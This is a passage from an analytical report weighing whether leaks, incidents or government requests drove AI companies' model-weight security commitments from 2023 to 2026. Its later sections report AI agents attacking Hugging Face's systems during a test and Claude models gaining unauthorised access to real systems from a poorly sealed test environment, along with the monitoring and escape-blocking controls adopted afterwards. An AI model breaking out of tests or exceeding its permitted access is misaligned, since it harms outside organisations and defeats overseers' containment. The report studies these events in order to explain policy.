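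Gladstone also had a commercial interest, since it sold AI briefings to officials and recommended that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. But Edouard Harris of Gladstone said that he and his colleagues, all former founders of AI start-ups, had been somewhat sceptical of regulation until people inside the companies changed their minds. Critics have good reason to discount Gladstone's more dramatic predictions, but suspicion about its motives is a weaker reason to reject what employees said about access to their own systems.

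The State Department distanced itself from the report. The report's first page says that it doesn't represent the views of the department or the government, and an official repeated this to Egan. In June the department told The Washington Times that the report was "just one of many sources" it might consult. It didn't answer TIME's question about whether it had decided to monitor AI as a result. Officials wanted to know about the risk, since they paid for the report, but that doesn't mean they agreed with its findings.

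Gladstone published another report in April 2025. War on the Rocks (2025) says it found significant weaknesses at every stage of AI development, including exposure to attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and Chinese parts that could give spies a way in. The article accepts these findings readily and attributes Gladstone's access to its relationship with the government, so the article isn't an independent check on them.

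### Whether a leak or theft moved the governments

An incident can change a company's policy indirectly, by alarming officials who then make demands of every company, but the dates rule out most such explanations for 2023. Google didn't learn of Ding's copying until December, after the White House commitments, the British document and the executive order. OpenAI didn't tell law enforcement about its intrusion, so officials probably didn't know of it. The State Department hired Gladstone in November 2022, before the LLaMA leak and, as far as outsiders know, before the OpenAI intrusion.

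The LLaMA leak is the remaining possibility. It was public, and senators wrote to Meta about it six weeks before the White House commitments. The phrase "unsanctioned release" also fits the leak better than it fits a spy's theft, since a spy would keep the copy secret. Limiting access to people whose jobs require it would have stopped Meta from sending the weights to outside researchers, unless Meta argued that sharing them this way already counted as a release.

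But the clause doesn't mention the leak, and the commitments wouldn't have covered LLaMA because it was not more powerful than the frontier models of the time. Ee and O'Brien point to a different worry among US officials, that adversaries such as China would steal models. Officials could have had that worry without any leak from an AI company.

The British chapter on weights cites a real breach, the SolarWinds campaign, as a reason for companies to check their suppliers, but that attack came through ordinary software and had nothing to do with AI. Officials also knew about the charges against Ding by the time of the Seoul summit, but the Seoul text mostly reused wording from before his arrest. The link between the LLaMA leak and the governments' requests is therefore *timing only*.

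### Grades for the requests

The White House commitments have a *documented link* to OpenAI's promises, because OpenAI mentioned the commitments in its framework and later reported its security work as progress on them. They have a weaker *supported link* to the basic protections in Anthropic's first framework, because those protections closely match the commitments but Anthropic credited them to RAND.

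The British request gets a rating of *timing only* as a cause of stronger commitments. It clearly led Anthropic to publish an answer, but in that answer Anthropic pointed to promises it had already made. The executive order is also rated *timing only*, though it may have had effects that appear in the confidential reports, which only the government and the companies can see.

The Seoul commitments have a *documented link* to the publication of Meta's framework, since Meta had agreed in writing to publish one by that date. Their link to the weight-security promises in the later frameworks is *supported*, because the commitments include such controls and so do nearly all the frameworks. Google DeepMind's first framework came out before the announcement, so its link to Seoul is *timing only*.

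The Gladstone report is rated *timing only*. OpenAI proposed new protections for weights less than eight weeks after the report came out, but no company appears to have credited it, and most of its recommendations were for Congress and federal agencies to carry out.

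## Other explanations, and incidents that companies did name as reasons

AI developers had reasons to guard their weights even without a breach or a government request. Their models were becoming more dangerous in the wrong hands, and competitors wanted to copy them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also named incidents as reasons for changing their safeguards, but none involved the theft of weights.

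### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not rule out that the model needed the standard. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before.

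Sonnet 3.7 was well below the policy's weapons threshold, but it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to protect its next frontier model under ASL-3, before knowing whether that model would need the stronger protections. It wanted the protections ready early, and it expected to have to correct its first attempt. Anthropic was still assessing Opus 4 when it released the model, and it kept the option of returning to weaker protections.

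This order of events makes capability a good explanation for the activation date. Anthropic had published the general rule in September 2023, twenty months before it activated the standard, so it did not invent the reason afterwards to hide a breach. But because the activation was precautionary, Anthropic had some choice about the timing, and a concern it did not mention could have led it to act sooner. The capability of Opus 4 also can't explain why Anthropic wrote the rule.

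Anthropic described four of its new security controls in detail and did not cite a breach as the reason for any of them:

- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic considered this control experimental. Building it had forced the company to trace how data left its internal systems, which also made attacks easier to detect. The limits were not yet low enough to make copying the weights very difficult, but Anthropic expected to get there. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.
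- **Two-person authorisation.** This was an automated form of the two-party control that Anthropic had recommended in July 2023.
- **Software control on staff machines.** Computers run only approved programs, which blocks simpler kinds of malicious software. Anthropic justified this by experience across the industry.
- **Review of code changes.** Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers and a cryptographic signature. Claude helps to review routine changes so that the checks do not slow engineers much.

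Many of the controls followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations. Past breaches presumably helped shape these practices, so a company that adopts them can learn from other organisations' incidents without having had one itself. Anthropic also credited outside auditors with suggesting important improvements to its first design. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, within the 5–10% it had expected to need.

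Anthropic has continued to explain its security plans by pointing to AI capabilities. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company said it expected AI to improve rapidly and listed preventing the theft of its models among the areas where the company had to improve quickly.

### Proliferation or intellectual property

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, had given a similar reason in late 2023. He told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file containing Claude's weights. He said Anthropic was much more concerned about keeping powerful technology away from people who would misuse it (non-proliferation) than about the file's value as intellectual property.

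Clinton had joined Anthropic about nine months earlier, close to the time of the LLaMA leak, but he did not cite the leak as a motive in the remarks VentureBeat published. He agreed that the open models then available did not pose the risks that most concerned Anthropic. The harm LLaMA itself could do is therefore less likely to have motivated him, though he could still have taken the leak as a warning about how files spread.

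VentureBeat did not quote OpenAI's security chief. It relied on OpenAI's October 2023 post for the company's position, and that post describes how OpenAI protected its weights but not why. Non-proliferation and commercial secrecy could each explain the protection.

William Falcon, chief executive of the AI software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to prevent proliferation, because capable weights were already free and people knew how to train more. If he was right, a company would have little reason to guard its weights except to protect its property. Nevo replied that he was not worried about current models, but thought it plausible that within two years models would matter a great deal to national security, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon.

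Anthropic's policy fits Clinton's explanation fairly well. Its stricter standard depends on whether a model has dangerous abilities, and it focuses on weights, leaving other intellectual property to the company's wider security programme. A company that cared only about property would protect anything valuable, including its training techniques, even if the model were harmless. Anthropic had also dropped a promise to prevent competitors from copying its less dangerous models by using the models' answers, although such copying could hurt its business.

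However, safety frameworks are biased evidence of a company's motives. A company can protect its property without publishing a policy, whereas a promise to prevent catastrophe is meant for outsiders. Companies would therefore mostly give safety as the reason in their frameworks, even if they funded security to protect commercial secrets.

### OpenAI's restrictions after DeepSeek

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security to protect its intellectual property from corporate espionage. Citing several people close to the company, the newspaper described stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which carries the opening of the report, OpenAI had been strengthening security since 2024 and sped up that work after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company,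 released a rival model in January 2025.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports the allegation that DeepSeek used ChatGPT data to train its R1 model. DeepSeek had not commented, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI installed biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection, a rule meant to protect model weights. OpenAI also practised "information tenting", under which employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance. While it was developing its o1 model, for example, employees could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had access to it.

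These measures would do little against distillation, because a competitor can collect a model's answers as an ordinary customer, without entering an office or reading a researcher's messages. To counter it, OpenAI would have to detect suspicious accounts or limit what they could collect. OpenAI was still reporting attempts by groups to distill its models in November 2026, when it released a model for security specialists, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

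DeepSeek's release could still have caused the restrictions by making the company more worried about competitors in general, since its remaining secrets become more valuable when a rival narrows the gap. But the release can't have been the original cause of information tenting, because OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and so had restricted that project before January 2025. Tenting fits the forum intrusion of 2023 better, for the same reason as the "information segmentation" that OpenAI announced in September 2024. But a company would also use tenting to keep a new product secret, so it is only weak evidence that the intrusion mattered.

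These press accounts all trace back to the Financial Times, so their agreement does not independently confirm its report. Design & Reuse's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025), which reposts another site's summary, reports that OpenAI denied that it was responding to competitors. OpenAI may have been playing down its concern, or the people who spoke to the Financial Times may have seen only part of the decision. Their testimony supports a link between DeepSeek's release and the faster pace of the security restrictions, but does not link the release to a promise in a safety framework.

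### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the incident as a reason for new safeguards. A second reason was that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack abilities in the company's Preparedness Framework.

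OpenAI linked some measures to only one of the two reasons. Immediately after the incident, it paused research-cluster work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might be at the Critical level, it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It took other measures for both reasons, including stronger isolation of risky programs and a two-week pause in one kind of training.

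Some of the changes took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Altman later said the company had moved 25% of its product engineers to security work as an immediate response. A company is unlikely to commit such resources only to look sorry, so these changes are better evidence than a blog post that OpenAI took the problem seriously, although Astra's abilities alone might have justified some of them.

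OpenAI also said that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover these safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported after a press briefing that the company was already rewriting the document. According to Axios, OpenAI stressed that the new measures were part of a wider tightening as models grew more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach.

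In the next three months OpenAI published a good deal about its safeguards:

- On 26 August, it released its findings and a technical report, with links to METR's separate investigation, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- On 1 September, it confirmed in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that the model was at the Critical level and therefore needed stronger safeguards.
- On 16 September, it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported.
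- On 18 November, it set out its approach to containing, testing and monitoring models, and to disclosing incidents, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

None of these is a new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI is not known to have published one by the end of November, more than three months after the announcement, and the April 2025 version was apparently still in force. The incident therefore has a *documented link* to OpenAI's practices and to its plan to revise the framework, but there is no revised text to compare with the old one.

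Even after an incident that everyone knew about, OpenAI changed its systems within weeks but took much longer to change its policy. The months between the forum intrusion in early 2023 and the first framework that December are therefore little reason to doubt that the intrusion influenced the framework.

In November OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, extensive access to its models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had admitted that political pressure forced it to agree. The quoted statement is milder than that, as OpenAI wrote that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent checks.

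### Anthropic's August post

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another on 4 August. Anthropic set out its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic's response closely matched the weakness. The first three incidents took place in an outside company's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic said it had relied largely on the environment's configuration when it needed several layers of defence. It paused its cybersecurity tests and built software to detect and block a model's attempts to leave a test environment. It also asked outside testers to check that the environment was sealed before each test and to monitor the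 test as it ran. In a later post on its investigation, Anthropic said it had added pre-release tests for the same kinds of behaviour.

Anthropic also listed measures that protect weights, but it did not attribute most of them to the incidents. It had begun a company-wide security effort in early April. By its account, its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more AI agents, and it was adding computing infrastructure quickly. During this effort, it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It said that the July incidents had underlined the importance of this work, and that its internal security had not contributed to them.

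Most of the controls on weights listed in the August post predate the July incidents. Without these dates, a reader could easily conclude that the incidents prompted the controls.

The earliest incident happened in April, the same month as the security effort, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. But Anthropic did not detect it for about three months. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incident could not have prompted the security effort if nobody at Anthropic knew about it at the time.

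Anthropic and OpenAI both moved product engineers to security work in 2026, but they gave different reasons. Anthropic moved roughly 150 in an effort that began in April, which it attributed to growing capability and infrastructure. OpenAI moved a quarter of its product engineers after an attack.

Anthropic's policy has not visibly changed in response. The latest known version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, dates from 8 July, before the company began its review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the policy since the previous report, and none concerns weight security.

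In November, Anthropic delayed training its next models, partly to improve the protection of weights, and denied that an incident was the reason. Mathur reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei considered this number typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Finding so many flaws could persuade a company to improve its security even if nobody had exploited them. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met its standards, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

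The table compares the reasons the companies gave in 2026 with a judgement, not made by the companies, of how useful each measure is against theft.

| Measure | When it began | Main reason given | Value against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fewer accounts with access to systems containing weights; outgoing traffic blocked by default | Company-wide effort from April 2026 | More capable models, more AI agents, new infrastructure | High |
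| OpenAI: stronger isolation of risky research work | After the July incident | Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | Some, because it closes routes out |
| Anthropic: software that stops models leaving test environments | After the July disclosures | Its own test incidents | Little |
| Anthropic: restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models | Announced November 2026 | A higher standard before the next models | High |

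Anthropic did not name an incident as the main reason for either of the measures that protect weights most directly. So rising model capability was the best explanation for its stronger weight security, even in the year when companies spoke most openly about incidents.

### The silence of 2023 and 2024

The 2026 posts show that OpenAI and Anthropic will sometimes name an incident, even an embarrassing one, as a reason for change. Anthropic also wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its own investigation and shown that it should strengthen its test environments. Anthropic could have cited the LLaMA leak in much the same way in July 2023 if the leak had been an important reason for its advice on securing models.

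The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic mentioned OpenAI's incident while admitting to its own, so it did not look like an attack on a competitor. In 2023 Anthropic had no comparable leak to disclose, and it had made joint commitments with Meta at the White House four days earlier.

The comparison is much weaker for OpenAI's forum intrusion, because OpenAI was able to keep it private, while the 2026 attacks affected other organisations that could have disclosed them. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents a week after it began reviewing its records, but a company that explains a public attack may still hide a theft that outsiders don't know about.

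Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company whose policy was influenced by an incident would say so 60% of the time if the incident was already public, but only 5% of the time if it was secret. Suppose also that a company never credits an incident that had no influence. Silence would then multiply the odds of influence by 0.4 for the public incident and by 0.95 for the secret one. Silence about the LLaMA leak would therefore be real evidence against its influence, but OpenAI's silence in December 2023 about the forum intrusion would be almost no evidence. OpenAI's continued silence after the Times published its report in July 2024 would be evidence of intermediate strength.

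Companies may also have become more open since 2023. According to Infobae, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that models had become capable enough to require thought about safety, security and alignment, and that this was new and a big cultural change. His remark fits poorly with Knight's claim that OpenAI had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. If Brockman is right, OpenAI's explanations in 2026 are a poor guide to how it would have explained itself in 2023.

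Once an incident is public, naming it as a reason for stronger security can also make a company look better, because it suggests that the company has learned a lesson. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have attributed some changes to the 2026 incidents that they would have made anyway. But lawsuits over such incidents give companies a reason to say less about later ones, especially those that nobody outside has noticed. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that it had tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hidden information from the public. Altman rejected that description.

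No AI developer is known to have cited the theft of its own weights to explain a policy change. The 2026 incidents don't show whether one would, because the victim of an attack has reasons to speak publicly. A company whose weights are stolen may prefer to keep the theft secret, and so may the spy who took them.
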